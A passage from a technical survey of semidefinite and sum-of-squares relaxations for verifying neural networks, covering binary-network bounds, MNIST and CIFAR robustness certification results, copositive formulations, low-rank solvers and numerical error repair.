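For two variables a and b with values ±1, the order-2 moment matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when the four products (1 ± a)(1 ± b) have nonnegative pseudo-moments. The earlier Krivine certificate for the running network used only such products, for the pairs {x₁, s₁}, {x₂, s₁}, {x₁, s₂} and {x₂, s₂}. A relaxation of level 2 and depth 4 therefore gives the exact bound of 2, using four extra 4×4 blocks instead of one 11×11 matrix.

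Level 2 does not improve the first-order bound for f alone, where f is the objective for the network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|. The true maximum of f is 2, and the first-order bound is 2.83. In the first-order solution, every variable has mean zero and the product of any two different variables has a mean of at most 0.707 in absolute value, so all the pairs pass the test.

At level 3, the subset {s₁, x₁, x₂} forces the product (1 − s₁x₁)(1 − s₁x₂) to have a nonnegative pseudo-moment. This gives

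P[s₁x₁ + s₁x₂] ≤ 1 + P[x₁x₂].

The first order limits the other two terms of f, because the square of s₂ − (x₁ − x₂) has a nonnegative pseudo-moment:

P[s₂x₁ − s₂x₂] ≤ 3/2 − P[x₁x₂].

Adding the two inequalities bounds f by 2.5. A second subset {s₂, x₁, x₂} replaces the 3/2 by 1, and the bound becomes exact.

If the second subset is {s₁, s₂, x₁} instead, the bound stays at 2.5. In one fictitious solution, s₁ equals x₁, the products x₁x₂ and s₂x₁ each average ½, and s₂x₂ averages −½. This solution satisfies the constraints on both subsets because each contains only two distinct variables once s₁ = x₁. The bounds from two relaxations with the same level and depth can therefore differ by 25%.

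In special cases, such as the pairs of units that Azuma and colleagues studied, theory shows in advance which blocks to use. For general problems, *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* does not specify how many subsets to use or how large they should be. Its experiments start from order 1 and cover combinatorial problems as well as neural networks. On small Lipschitz problems, the gap closed at levels between 4 and 8, so the subsets did not have to be as large as the whole problem.

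The gains were weaker for local Lipschitz constants, plausibly because a local constant depends more on the constraints that tie each unit's derivative to the network's input. Each of these constraints contains a weighted sum of all the inputs, which does not fit in a subset of four or eight variables. Multiplying the constraint by a square from a small subset creates products of degree 3 or more with variables outside the subset, and no matrix in the relaxation constrains their pseudo-moments. Robustness problems with wide ReLU layers have the same difficulty.

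### A linear program that beats the first-order SDP

Binary networks avoid part of this difficulty because their hidden units output only 1 or −1, so the square of each output is 1. Since their weights are also limited to −1, 0 or 1, bitwise operations can replace most of the arithmetic, which saves memory and power and makes these networks suitable for small embedded devices (Kim and Luedtke, 2025, *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*).

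A binary unit computes y = sign(v), where v = w·x + b is its weighted input. Yang and colleagues encode this by

y² = 1,  yv ≥ 0.

The equation restricts y to two values, and the inequality gives y the same sign as v. If v is zero, both values are allowed. Allowing both can only raise the maximum, so an upper bound remains valid.

The standard alternative describes the unit by linear inequalities. Suppose that the unit has n nonzero weights, that its inputs lie in [−1, 1], and that |b| < n. Then v lies between b − n and b + n, and

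y ≥ 2v/(n + b) − 1,  y ≤ 2v/(n − b) + 1.

The first inequality forces y to be 1 when v reaches its upper limit, and the second forces y to be −1 at the lower limit. Together with the requirement that y is 1 or −1, they describe the unit exactly. The linear programming relaxation lets y take any value in [−1, 1].

The first-order SDP can give a looser bound than the linear program, although it gave a tighter one for the running network. One example is a unit that outputs the majority vote of three units in the previous layer, so that v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and b = 0. The first linear inequality becomes 2v/3 − 1 − y ≤ 0. If the left-hand side is the objective, its true maximum is 0, and the linear program gives this value directly.

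The first-order SDP cannot prove it. If all three inputs equal 1 and y is a fair coin independent of them, the product yv is 3 half of the time and −3 otherwise. Its average is 0, which satisfies the only constraint that connects y to v. The objective averages 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. A slightly different choice of pseudo-moments raises it to √5 − 1, about 1.24, which is the exact first-order bound.

Yang and colleagues use the coin solution, for a unit of any size, to argue that every binary network with at least two hidden layers has some linear objective on which the first-order SDP is worse than the linear program. Their proof does not show that the constraints of the earlier layers permit the required inputs. The weakness still appeared in their tests, where the linear program gave a tighter bound than the plain first-order SDP on eight of the eleven random networks with no zero weights.

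At order 2 the problem disappears. When y² = 1, expanding the right-hand side confirms that

(n + b)(1 + y) − 2v = (y − 1)v + (1 + y)(n − w·x).

The left-hand side is nonnegative exactly when the first linear inequality holds. Both terms on the right have second-order certificates. The first equals ½(1 − y)² · yv, which is a square times the constraint yv ≥ 0. If the unit's inputs are also ±1, the second is a sum of squares, with one term ¼(1 + y)²(1 − wₖxₖ)² for each nonzero weight. A similar identity gives the other linear inequality, and the argument extends to continuous inputs in the first layer with small changes. Every bound from the linear program therefore has a second-order certificate, so the second-order bound is never looser.

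### Adding products to the first order

The full second order is too large for these networks, but the two terms in the identity are only quadratic once y² has been replaced by 1. They contain products such as yxₖ, which already have entries in the order-1 moment matrix. One can therefore impose their nonnegativity directly at order 1. Yang and colleagues replace yv ≥ 0 by four constraints for each unit:

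- (y + 1)v ≥ 0 and (y − 1)v ≥ 0,
- (1 + y)(n − w·x) ≥ 0 and (1 − y)(n + w·x) ≥ 0.

The first two constraints describe the sign function exactly, and their average is the old constraint yv ≥ 0. The other two, which Yang and colleagues call tautologies, are redundant. They come from multiplying the bounds −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and −n ≤ w·x ≤ n, so they hold whether or not y is the sign of v.

A constraint that removes no feasible point can still tighten a relaxation, because first-order certificates cannot multiply two constraints together but can use a product that is supplied as a constraint. With the four constraints above, the identity for the linear inequality is a first-order certificate, because it adds (y − 1)v and (1 + y)(n − w·x) with constant multipliers. The strengthened relaxation is therefore at least as tight as both the plain first-order SDP and the linear program for every linear objective.

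For the majority vote, the first pair of constraints excludes the coin solution, because (y − 1)v would average −3. Adding that pair alone lowers the bound from 1.24 to 0.5. The remaining fictitious solution gives each input a mean of ½, y a mean of −½, and yxₖ a mean of ½, with the three inputs always equal. The first tautology rules this solution out, because (1 + y)(3 − v) would average −1.5. The bound then drops to 0, the true maximum.

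The added constraints are a selection from the second order. The pair that contains v comes from multiplying yv ≥ 0 by the squares (1 − y)² and (1 + y)². The tautologies are sums over the unit's inputs of the terms (1 + y)(1 − wₖxₖ) and (1 − y)(1 + wₖxₖ). For ±1 variables, each term is one of the conditions that level 2 of the sublevel hierarchy imposes on the pair {y, xₖ}. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 units has up to 642,000 such pairs. The summed form needs only two tautologies per unit, or 2,000 in total, but is weaker than imposing every term separately. The conic formulation takes a related idea further by requiring all the entries of a matrix to be nonnegative.

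Tests on 26 random binary networks measured how much the extra constraints help. The true maxima are unknown, but a smaller upper bound is tighter. The table gives a selection, with semidefinite solving times in seconds:

| Inputs and hidden layers | Nonzero weights per unit | Linear program | Plain first order | With added products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–100–100 | all | 78.83 | 78.64 (427 s) | 24.71 (414 s) |
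| 500–100–100 | all | 77.89 | 78.58 (722 s) | 27.17 (795 s) |
| 300, then five layers of 100 | all | 80.99 | 80.95 (1,803 s) | 28.62 (1,012 s) |
| 1,000–300–300 | 10 | 297.99 | 283.95 (1,094 s) | 242.60 (1,203 s) |
| 3,000–2,000–1,000 | 2 | 999.97 | 996.68 (649 s) | 982.09 (663 s) |

The added products gave the tightest bound on all 26 networks. On dense networks they cut the bound by more than half and usually shortened the solving time. The improvement was much smaller when each unit had only two or three nonzero weights.

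### Certifying MNIST images

Yang and colleagues then trained two MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs. About 34% of the weights are zero in the first network, BNN₁, and about 19% in the second, BNN₂. Both classify more than 95% of the test images correctly. The comparison includes a mixed-integer program, which keeps the linear inequalities but requires each hidden unit to be 1 or −1. Its solver, Gurobi, splits the problem into cases and uses linear bounds to discard them. Gurobi had 600 seconds per image and only had to decide whether an attack exists, which is easier than finding the largest margin.

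The next table covers the first 100 test images. The radius is the largest allowed change per pixel, in grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The SDP is the strengthened first-order relaxation, and times are averages per image.

| Network and radius | Certified by linear program | Certified by SDP | Certified by mixed-integer solver | Attack found by mixed-integer solver | SDP time | Mixed-integer time |
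|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN₁, 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| BNN₁, 0.50 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 4 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| BNN₁, 1.00 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 15 | 10.8 s | 252 s |
| BNN₁, 1.50 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 38.3 s | 428 s |
| BNN₂, 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 3 | 12.0 s | 2.2 s |
| BNN₂, 0.50 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 9 | 42.4 s | 221 s |
| BNN₂, 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 139 s | 456 s |

The linear program takes less than a tenth of a second, but it becomes almost useless as the radius grows. On BNN₁, the SDP closed on average 21%, 33%, 46% and 53% of the gap between the linear bound and the largest margin found by random sampling, at the four radii respectively. The SDP's advantage in the number of images certified is also larger on BNN₂, which has more nonzero weights.

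These are very small changes to an image. A radius of 1.00 is one grey level, whereas the ε = 0.1 used in the MNIST tests of ReLU networks allows about 25 levels. Small radii also help explain the short solving times. A dense random network with fewer units took several minutes on a server, so most units in the trained networks probably kept the same state under every allowed change.

The mixed-integer solver certified more images than the SDP in every row, and it also found attacks, which the SDP cannot do. Its weakness is that solving time can grow quickly with the radius. For one image on BNN₁, it needed 1.4 seconds at radius 1.25 and 15.7 seconds at 1.50, and it timed out at 1.75. The SDP certified the same image at all three radii, in 10, 29 and 38 seconds. Loose linear bounds are a likely cause, because they leave the solver with more cases to split.

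Yang and colleagues report an average speedup of 4.5 times over the mixed-integer solver for these attacks. However, a fast answer of "unknown" is less useful than a slow proof, and on the images that the SDP certified, the mixed-integer solver was faster on average in five of the seven settings. The SDP was faster only at the largest radius for each network.

### Euclidean attacks and a larger network

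The semidefinite approach does better when the attacker's limit is on the L2 norm of the whole change. This limit is a single quadratic inequality, which fits directly into the SDP, but it turns the mixed-integer linear program into a harder nonlinear one. The radii below are in the paper's units:

| Network and L2 radius | Certified by SDP | Certified by mixed-integer solver | SDP time | Mixed-integer time |
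|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN₁, 10 | 70 | 93 | 5.2 s | 33 s |
| BNN₁, 20 | 36 | 30 | 19.5 s | 447 s |
| BNN₁, 30 | 13 | 6 | 34.2 s | 556 s |
| BNN₂, 5 | 81 | 96 | 8.6 s | 3.3 s |
| BNN₂, 10 | 46 | 58 | 19.0 s | 273 s |
| BNN₂, 15 | 27 | 23 | 63.2 s | 476 s |

The reported speedup here averages 11.4 times. This figure is more reliable than the one for pixel-wise attacks because the speedup is still about tenfold when only the images that the SDP certified are counted. At the larger radii, the SDP also certified more images within the time limit. In one case at radius 30, it finished in 10.5 seconds, while the mixed-integer solver took 555. The exception is the smallest radius on BNN₂, where the mixed-integer solver certified more images in less time.

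A further test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 units. The network is only 47.66% accurate, and it labelled 22 of the first 40 test images correctly. At a reported radius of 0.2/255, the SDP certified four of the 22. The mixed-integer solver certified one of these four in nine seconds, while the SDP took 345 seconds. It could not decide the other three within an hour, whereas the SDP certified each in 9 to 20 minutes. The mixed-integer solver also found attacks on 12 images, most of them in less than two seconds. The SDP spent at least several minutes on each of these 12 without a result.

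The two methods therefore complement each other. A quick search for attacks can identify many images that are not robust, and the SDP can help with robust images on which linear bounds are too loose. Yang and colleagues propose replacing the linear bounds in a branch-and-bound solver with their SDP bounds, but they did not build such a solver. Each bound would be tighter but would take seconds or minutes instead of a fraction of a second, so the solver would have to examine far fewer cases to save time overall. Their method also has the limitations of interior-point solvers.

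### Stronger linear constraints

The mixed-integer formulation in these tests was fairly basic, and redundant constraints can strengthen it too. Kim and Luedtke attribute its difficulty to "big-M" constraints, which are linear inequalities with a large constant that removes their effect for one value of a 0–1 variable. The linear description of the sign function has this form. When the 0–1 variable takes a fractional value, the constraint is only partly enforced, and the linear bound is loose.

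Their method works through the network one layer at a time. Starting from the allowed inputs, it checks whether each unit in the first layer can take both values, and fixes those that cannot. The fixed units narrow the set of possible inputs to the second layer, where the procedure repeats. If this is not enough, the method looks for pairs of units in the same layer that can never take a particular combination of values. For example, if 0–1 outputs p and r are never both 1, it adds the constraint p + r ≤ 1. Each check is a small integer program over a single layer, with no big-M constraints.

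With these inequalities, Kim and Luedtke verified binary networks against larger changes than earlier integer-programming methods could handle in limited time. Their main experiments limit the sum of the changes to all pixels and treat pixel values as discrete, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues. Still, Kim and Luedtke's results suggest that part of the SDP's advantage at large radii came from testing it against a weak formulation.

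A semidefinite relaxation could use the same information about pairs. In ±1 form, two units a and c that are never both 1 satisfy (1 + a)(1 + c) = 0. This equation is quadratic, so an order-1 relaxation can include it whenever the two units share a block. It implies the linear inequality a + c ≤ 0.

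## An exact conic formulation and its own hierarchy

Yang and colleagues tightened the first-order relaxation for binary networks by adding a few products of known inequalities. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) derives a formulation for ReLU networks that automatically includes all such pairwise products and is exact until its last condition is relaxed. The paper uses this formulation to explain why earlier semidefinite bounds were loose.

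### Splitting each unit into two nonnegative parts

Let v be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and put q = y − v. Then v = y − q, and the unit's constraints become

y ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, yq = 0.

So y is the positive part of v, q is the negative part, and at least one is zero. Brown and colleagues split the network's inputs in the same way and turn each inequality on the inputs into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable. For example, x ≤ 1 becomes x + s = 1 with s ≥ 0. Let λ be the vector of all these nonnegative variables. Verification now means maximizing a linear function c·λ subject to linear equations aₖ·λ = bₖ, the conditions yq = 0, and λ ≥ 0.

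The next step introduces a matrix Λ for the products of the entries of λ. A matrix is completely positive if it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries. (Positive semidefinite matrices have the same form, but B may contain any real numbers.) The theorem states that the true maximum equals the maximum of c·λ under these conditions:

- aₖ·λ = bₖ and aₖᵀΛaₖ = bₖ² for every linear equation,
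- Λ[yq] = 0 for every split variable,
- the matrix with blocks Λ, λ, λᵀ and 1 is completely positive.

Every real run of the network satisfies them, with Λ = λλᵀ. For the converse, take any solution and write its matrix as a sum of terms (λᵏ, ξₖ)(λᵏ, ξₖ)ᵀ without negative entries. The 1 in the corner gives Σξₖ² = 1. Each linear equation a·λ = b gives

Σ ξₖ(a·λᵏ) = b and Σ (a·λᵏ)² = b².

This is the equality case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a·λᵏ = ξₖb for every k. The entry Λ[yq] is a sum of nonnegative products, so it is zero only if every product is zero. Therefore, whenever ξₖ > 0, λᵏ/ξₖ satisfies all the network's constraints and describes a real run. Terms with ξₖ = 0 add nothing to λ, so λ is an average of real runs with weights ξₖ², and c·λ cannot exceed the true maximum. Brown and colleagues derive the result from a more general theorem that Samuel Burer published in 2009.

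The problem is now convex, and everything in it except the last condition is linear. It is no easier to solve, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, as Hou, Tang and Toh (2025) note in *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations*. A brute-force search is hard because it must check exponentially many combinations of active and inactive states. In the conic formulation, the difficulty comes entirely from the cone, so one can relax only the cone and leave the description of the network unchanged.

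### Copositive matrices and Parrilo's levels

Certificates for this problem use copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix M is copositive if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. To prove a bound γ, one adds constant multiples of the equations to γ − c·λ and shows that the result is the quadratic form of a copositive matrix in the variables (λ, 1). Checking copositivity is co-NP-complete, so this condition also needs a tractable substitute.

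Parrilo's 2000 thesis supplied one. Every nonnegative number is a square, so replace each xᵢ by tᵢ². Level r of his hierarchy consists of the matrices M for which

(t₁² + … + tₙ²)ʳ · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼtᵢ²tⱼ²

is a sum of squares. Each level contains the one before it. Level 0 consists of the matrices M = P + N, where P is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. On the other side of the duality, level 0 replaces "completely positive" by "doubly nonnegative", which means positive semidefinite with no negative entries. The resulting doubly nonnegative relaxation is an SDP with one extra inequality per matrix entry.

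For matrices of side at most 4, the two conditions coincide. At side 5 they separate, and the classical example is the Horn matrix H, whose quadratic form is

xᵀHx = (x₁ + … + x₅)² − 4(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₄ + x₂x₅ + x₃x₅).

H is copositive but not in level 0. It is in level 1, and *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph* (Vargas and Laurent, 2023) reproduces Parrilo's explicit sum of squares.

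In their description, level 1 adds the requirement that an n × n matrix X be a sum of n doubly nonnegative matrices X⁽¹⁾, …, X⁽ⁿ⁾, with entry (j, k) of X⁽ⁱ⁾ unchanged when i, j and k are permuted. Every completely positive matrix can be split this way by dividing each of its terms bbᵀ among the n matrices in proportion to the entries of b. The entries of X⁽ⁱ⁾ then stand for products of three variables, which level 0 does not constrain.

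The moment hierarchy handles the network's constraints differently. Raising its order gives those constraints multipliers of higher degree, such as the x₂ that exposed the cancelling errors in the running network. In Parrilo's hierarchy, the multipliers of the network's equations remain constants at every level, and only the approximation of the cone improves. The matrix sizes differ as well. With N inputs and hidden units and m input inequalities, the lowest level has a matrix of side 2N + m + 1, if the outputs appear only in the objective:

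| | Moment hierarchy, order 1 | Moment hierarchy, order 2 | Parrilo, level 0 | Parrilo, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running network | side 5 | side 15 | side 13 | 13 matrices of side 13 |
| 784–500 classifier | side 1,285 | side 826,255 | side 4,137 | 4,137 matrices of side 4,137 |

Level 0 for the classifier also has about 8.6 million nonnegativity constraints.

Both sequences converge to the exact maximum when the inputs lie in a box. Parrilo's levels converge because their feasible matrices form bounded sets that shrink to the set of completely positive matrices. Neither sequence has a fixed stage that is always exact. Vargas and Laurent recall that for every n ≥ 5, each level excludes some copositive matrices, and Laurent and Vargas (2022), in *On the Exactness of Sum-of-Squares Approximations*, note that for n ≥ 6 some lie outside all the levels. The argument at the corner (1,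 1) of the running network also applies here, so no level contains a certificate for the exact value 2. At best, certificates from a single level could prove bounds arbitrarily close to 2.

Until recently, nobody had shown explicitly that levels beyond the first add anything for 5×5 matrices. *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (Shen and Zhong, 2026) gives rational matrices that separate level 2 from level 1, level 3 from level 2, and level 4 from level 3. Shen and Zhong started from the Horn matrix with rescaled rows and columns. Rescaling never changes whether a matrix is copositive or belongs to level 0, but it can take a matrix out of a higher level. For a network, the bound at level 1 or above may therefore depend on the units used for each variable.

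### What nonnegative products do to the running network

In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, the product of any two of the linear inequalities has a nonnegative pseudo-moment. Brown and colleagues prove that this follows from the conditions already listed, so adding such products as constraints does not tighten the relaxation.

For a single unit with v between −k and u, where k and u are positive, two of these products are enough to recover the triangle relaxation:

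1 − y/u − q/k = (1 − y/u − q/k)² + y(u − v)/u² + q(v + k)/k² − (1/u + 1/k)²yq.

The left-hand side is nonnegative exactly when y lies on or below the upper side of the triangle. The doubly nonnegative bound on the interval [−5, 1] is therefore the true maximum, 1, whereas the first-order bound was 1.125. For any network with one hidden layer and inputs in a box, the new relaxation is at least as tight as both the triangle relaxation and the first-order SDP.

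The fictitious first-order solution of the running network violates the new conditions. In that solution, q₁ is −0.293 when x₂ = 1 and 0.707 when x₂ = −1, so its average is positive. Multiplying q₁ by the slack 1 + x₂ doubles it in the first case and makes it zero in the second, so the average of q₁(1 + x₂) is −0.293. This average is an entry of a matrix that must be doubly nonnegative, so it cannot be negative.

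The bound drops from 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162, which removes about 61% of the gap to the true maximum of 2. Substituting q₁ = y₁ − x₁ − x₂ and q₂ = y₂ − x₁ + x₂ confirms the certificate:

√10 − 1 − y₁ − y₂ = (√10/4)(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 4/√10)² + (√10/4)(y₁ − y₂ − (1 + 2/√10)x₂)²
 + (√10/4)(1 − x₁²) + (7√10/20 − 1)(1 − x₂²)
 + q₁(1 + x₂) + q₂(1 − x₂) − (√10/2)(y₁q₁ + y₂q₂).

The third line contains the only two products that the first-order relaxation lacks.

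Level 0 cannot give a smaller bound. To show this, we represent 1, x₁ and x₂ by vectors of length 1, with x₂ perpendicular to the other two and the dot product of 1 and x₁ equal to 3√10/5 − 1, about 0.897. We then choose y₁ and y₂ so that both squares in the certificate are zero. The positive and negative parts of each input x can be (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, whose dot product is zero because x has length 1. All the required dot products are then nonnegative, and y₁ + y₂ averages √10 − 1.

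### Comparison with earlier semidefinite relaxations

Brown and colleagues used their formulation to list what earlier relaxations leave out. The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues does not require Λ to be nonnegative and omits the squared versions of the network's equations. The relaxation of Fazlyab and colleagues requires products of positive and negative parts to be nonnegative, but not all the other entries. Limits on the hidden units partly compensate for the omissions in the first relaxation, and products of input inequalities partly compensate in the second. Ben Batten and colleagues later added the upper side of the triangle to the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues.

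The tests used 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and one output. Weights and biases were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each input ranged over [−1, 0.1]. A mixed-integer solver computed the exact optimum. The doubly nonnegative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. Fazlyab's and Batten's relaxations were sometimes exact, and Raghunathan's never was. All three had median errors orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative relaxation's.

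Brown and colleagues also removed constraints one at a time. The relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000 without nonnegativity of Λ and from 63 to 40,000 without the squared network equations. Removing the linear input equations weakened the bound least and sometimes left it exact.

The first of these figures overstates how much nonnegativity matters to an SDP that limits the inputs. In this formulation, the quadratic box constraint (1 − x)(1 + x) ≥ 0 is one of the nonnegative entries. Deleting all of those entries also removes this constraint, so the bound for the running network becomes infinite, as it does in the first-order relaxation without the constraint. The same happens in any one-layer network where some undecided unit pushes the objective in the harmful direction, which includes almost all the random networks. The huge but finite errors probably reflect where the solver stopped.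 The comparison with published relaxations, which limit the inputs, is better evidence of how much nonnegativity matters.

The formulation also shows that the relaxation's bound is exact whenever its optimal matrix is completely positive, which is a weaker condition than having rank one. Brown and colleagues constructed a network with two inputs and three hidden layers whose worst case occurs at all four corners of the input box. They numerically factored the optimal matrix into nonnegative factors and got four terms, each of which gave one of the corners.

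### A rank-2 version and its certificates

Interior-point methods scale poorly on the doubly nonnegative relaxation because the number of constraints grows with the square of the matrix dimension. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the n × n matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This Burer–Monteiro factorization makes the matrix positive semidefinite automatically and reduces the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n. However, the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

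Like any pseudo-moments that may not be optimal, a local optimum YYᵀ gives a valid upper bound only with a proof that no other feasible matrix does better. The proof consists of multipliers for the constraints, which combine with the objective into a certificate matrix S. If S is positive semidefinite, it supplies the sum of squares in a certificate like the one for √10 − 1. *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* (2024) explains that a stationary point of the factorized problem meets every optimality condition of the SDP except possibly S being positive semidefinite.

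For many SDPs, only one set of multipliers fits a given solution, so checking S is quick. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, many entries of the matrix are zero and the corresponding constraints overlap, so many sets of multipliers fit the same solution. The set the solver returns may give an S with a negative eigenvalue even at the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S.

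On 100 random networks of the same size as those of Brown and colleagues, the rank-2 version matched the exact optimum to within 10⁻⁴ in 95% of cases, and the search found a certificate in each of these. Zhang and colleagues then varied the width of a single hidden layer, and separately the number of hidden layers of four units, with 100 networks per setting. The rank-2 version reached the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. The first-order bounds loosened as the networks grew. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most failures came from local optima. The search never certified a suboptimal solution, but in 0.075% of cases it ran out of time before certifying a solution that matched the exact optimum.

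In principle, a failed search for multipliers is inconclusive even with unlimited time. Hou and colleagues show that pairing each linear equation with its square forces every feasible matrix to be singular. The relaxation then has no strictly feasible point, so suitable multipliers need not exist. They recommend a better-behaved equivalent form that multiplies each equation by every variable, and they solve it with their own low-rank method. Their experiments use general mixed-binary quadratic programs.

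The timing results are more preliminary than the accuracy results. Zhang and colleagues timed networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k units and k outputs. The factorized solve was slower than the interior-point method for small k, but its time grew roughly linearly, while the interior-point method's grew much faster. At k = 11, or 121 hidden units, the interior-point method ran out of memory. However, all the weights were 1, all the biases were 0, and the input set was a single point, so evaluating the network once would have given the answer. The timings also exclude the search for a certificate, which is an SDP of the same size as the original relaxation. Until that search takes less time, the method does not produce certified bounds faster than solving the relaxation directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that any multipliers that make S positive semidefinite suffice, so the search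 could stop early.

It is largely unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight on trained networks, but one case is encouraging. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) approached the problem from the dual side, using multipliers built from copositive matrices. They replaced these matrices with nonnegative ones, which gives nearly the same relaxation, and proved that the resulting multipliers include those of Fazlyab and colleagues. They applied the method to one image and an MNIST classifier with 500 hidden units. For changes of Euclidean length at most 0.1, all but 26 units had a known state, and solving the remaining problem took 2,289 seconds. The output could move by at most 0.1416, which rules out a change of label because it is below the threshold of 0.1485. The optimal matrix had rank one, so the bound was exact, and the matrix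 yielded a worst-case image that moved the output by 0.1416.

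## Solving cost, numerical error and comparison with other verifiers

Most of the solving times given so far come from interior-point solvers, often the commercial program MOSEK. To maximize a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix X, such a solver adds μ·log det X to the objective. This term falls to minus infinity as X approaches a singular matrix, so it keeps X positive definite. The solver takes a Newton step toward the maximum of the combined objective, reduces μ, and repeats. A few dozen steps usually bring it close to the optimum, almost regardless of the problem's size, but the computation per step grows quickly with size.

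### The cost of one Newton step

If the program has one N × N matrix and m linear equations, each step solves a system of m equations in m unknowns, which is usually dense. Setting up the system takes up to about mN³ + m²N² operations, solving it takes about m³, and storing it takes m² numbers. In the search for a certificate, each monomial of degree up to 2d contributes one equation, so m is the number of pseudo-moments. At order 2, memory therefore grows as the eighth power of the number of variables, and solving time as the twelfth.

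In double precision, the system of equations takes 0.9 GB for 20 variables, 17 GB for 30, 147 GB for 40 and 169 TB for 100. The Gram matrix for 100 variables would take only 0.2 GB. Splitting the variables into cliques reduces the memory needed for both.

Order 1 takes much less computation because the solver can use the moment matrix as X. All its entries stand for different monomials, so the only constraints are those of the network, a few per unit. Solving time then grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with specialized solvers and hardware acceleration.

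### Loss of accuracy at higher orders

Interior-point methods need a positive definite feasible moment matrix, and the ReLU equation rules this out at order 2. The polynomial h = y(y − v) has degree 2, so its coefficients form a vector c indexed by the rows of the order-2 moment matrix M. Requiring P[hq] = 0 for every q of degree at most 2 is equivalent to Mc = 0. Every feasible M is therefore singular, and the solver has to approach a set on which its penalty term is infinite. This does not happen at order 1, because the rows stop at degree 1. One remedy is to replace y² by yv everywhere and drop the redundant rows, as the ±1 form did with its squares.

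A unit whose input v is always 0 shows how much a small error can matter. Its equation becomes y² = 0, so y must be 0. If the solver satisfies P[y²] = 0 only to within 10⁻⁸, the inequality P[y]² ≤ P[y²] still allows P[y] to be 10⁻⁴. The certificate has the same weakness in another form:

ε − y = (1/4ε)(2ε − y)² − (1/4ε)y².

This identity proves y ≤ ε for every positive ε, but the multiplier of the equation grows from 2,500 at ε = 10⁻⁴ to 250,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶, and large multipliers magnify rounding errors.

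Poor scaling also worsens numerical error. If a unit's output ranges up to 10, its fourth moment can reach 10,000, and the solver has to handle entries that large alongside entries of size 1. Rescaling every variable to [−1, 1] helps, but high-degree monomials still take similar values on that interval, so the moment matrix remains nearly singular.

### Turning approximate output into a proof

A solver returns rounded numbers, so the identity behind the bound holds only approximately. One can still extract a rigorous bound by first scaling all the variables, including the hidden units, to lie in [−1, 1]. Let the Gram matrix of σ₀ be N × N with smallest eigenvalue −δ, and let e be the vector of differences between the coefficients on the two sides of the identity.

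Every monomial lies between −1 and 1 on the box. The quadratic form of the Gram matrix is at least −δ times the sum of N squared monomials, so it is at least −δN. The coefficient errors contribute at least −Σ|e|. Adding δN + Σ|e| to γ therefore gives a valid bound.

Constraint multipliers need the same treatment. If σⱼ has a Gram matrix of side Nⱼ with least eigenvalue −δⱼ, and gⱼ never exceeds Bⱼ, the product σⱼgⱼ is at least −δⱼNⱼBⱼ on the feasible set. The full repair is

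F ≤ γ + δN + Σⱼ δⱼNⱼBⱼ + Σ|e|,

where δ or δⱼ counts as zero if the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The multipliers of equations need no correction, since they may take either sign, and rounding them only changes e.

Consider a single ReLU with input v in [−1, 1], whose largest output is 1. An exact order-1 certificate is

1 − y = ¼(1 − v)² + (y − v/2 − ½)² + ½(1 − v²) − y(y − v).

Suppose that a solver returns γ = 0.999, a multiplier of 0.4999 for 1 − v², a multiplier of −1 for the ReLU equation, and this Gram matrix:

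| | 1 | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.499 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **v** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **y** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The reported bound of 0.999 is false, because y = 1 when v = 1. The constant terms on the two sides of the identity are 0.999 and 0.9989, and the coefficients of v² are 0 and 0.0001, so Σ|e| = 0.0002. The least eigenvalue is just above −0.000334, so δN = 0.001002. The repaired bound is 0.999 + 0.001002 + 0.0002 = 1.000202, which is valid and very close to the true maximum.

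The repair counts as a proof only if e and the eigenvalue bound are computed without rounding error, which requires rational or interval arithmetic. The correction also grows with the number of variables. If every coefficient is off by 10⁻⁸, the correction Σ|e| is about 0.0001 for a full second-order certificate in 20 variables and 0.046 for one in 100 variables. The larger correction could exceed the margin to be proved.

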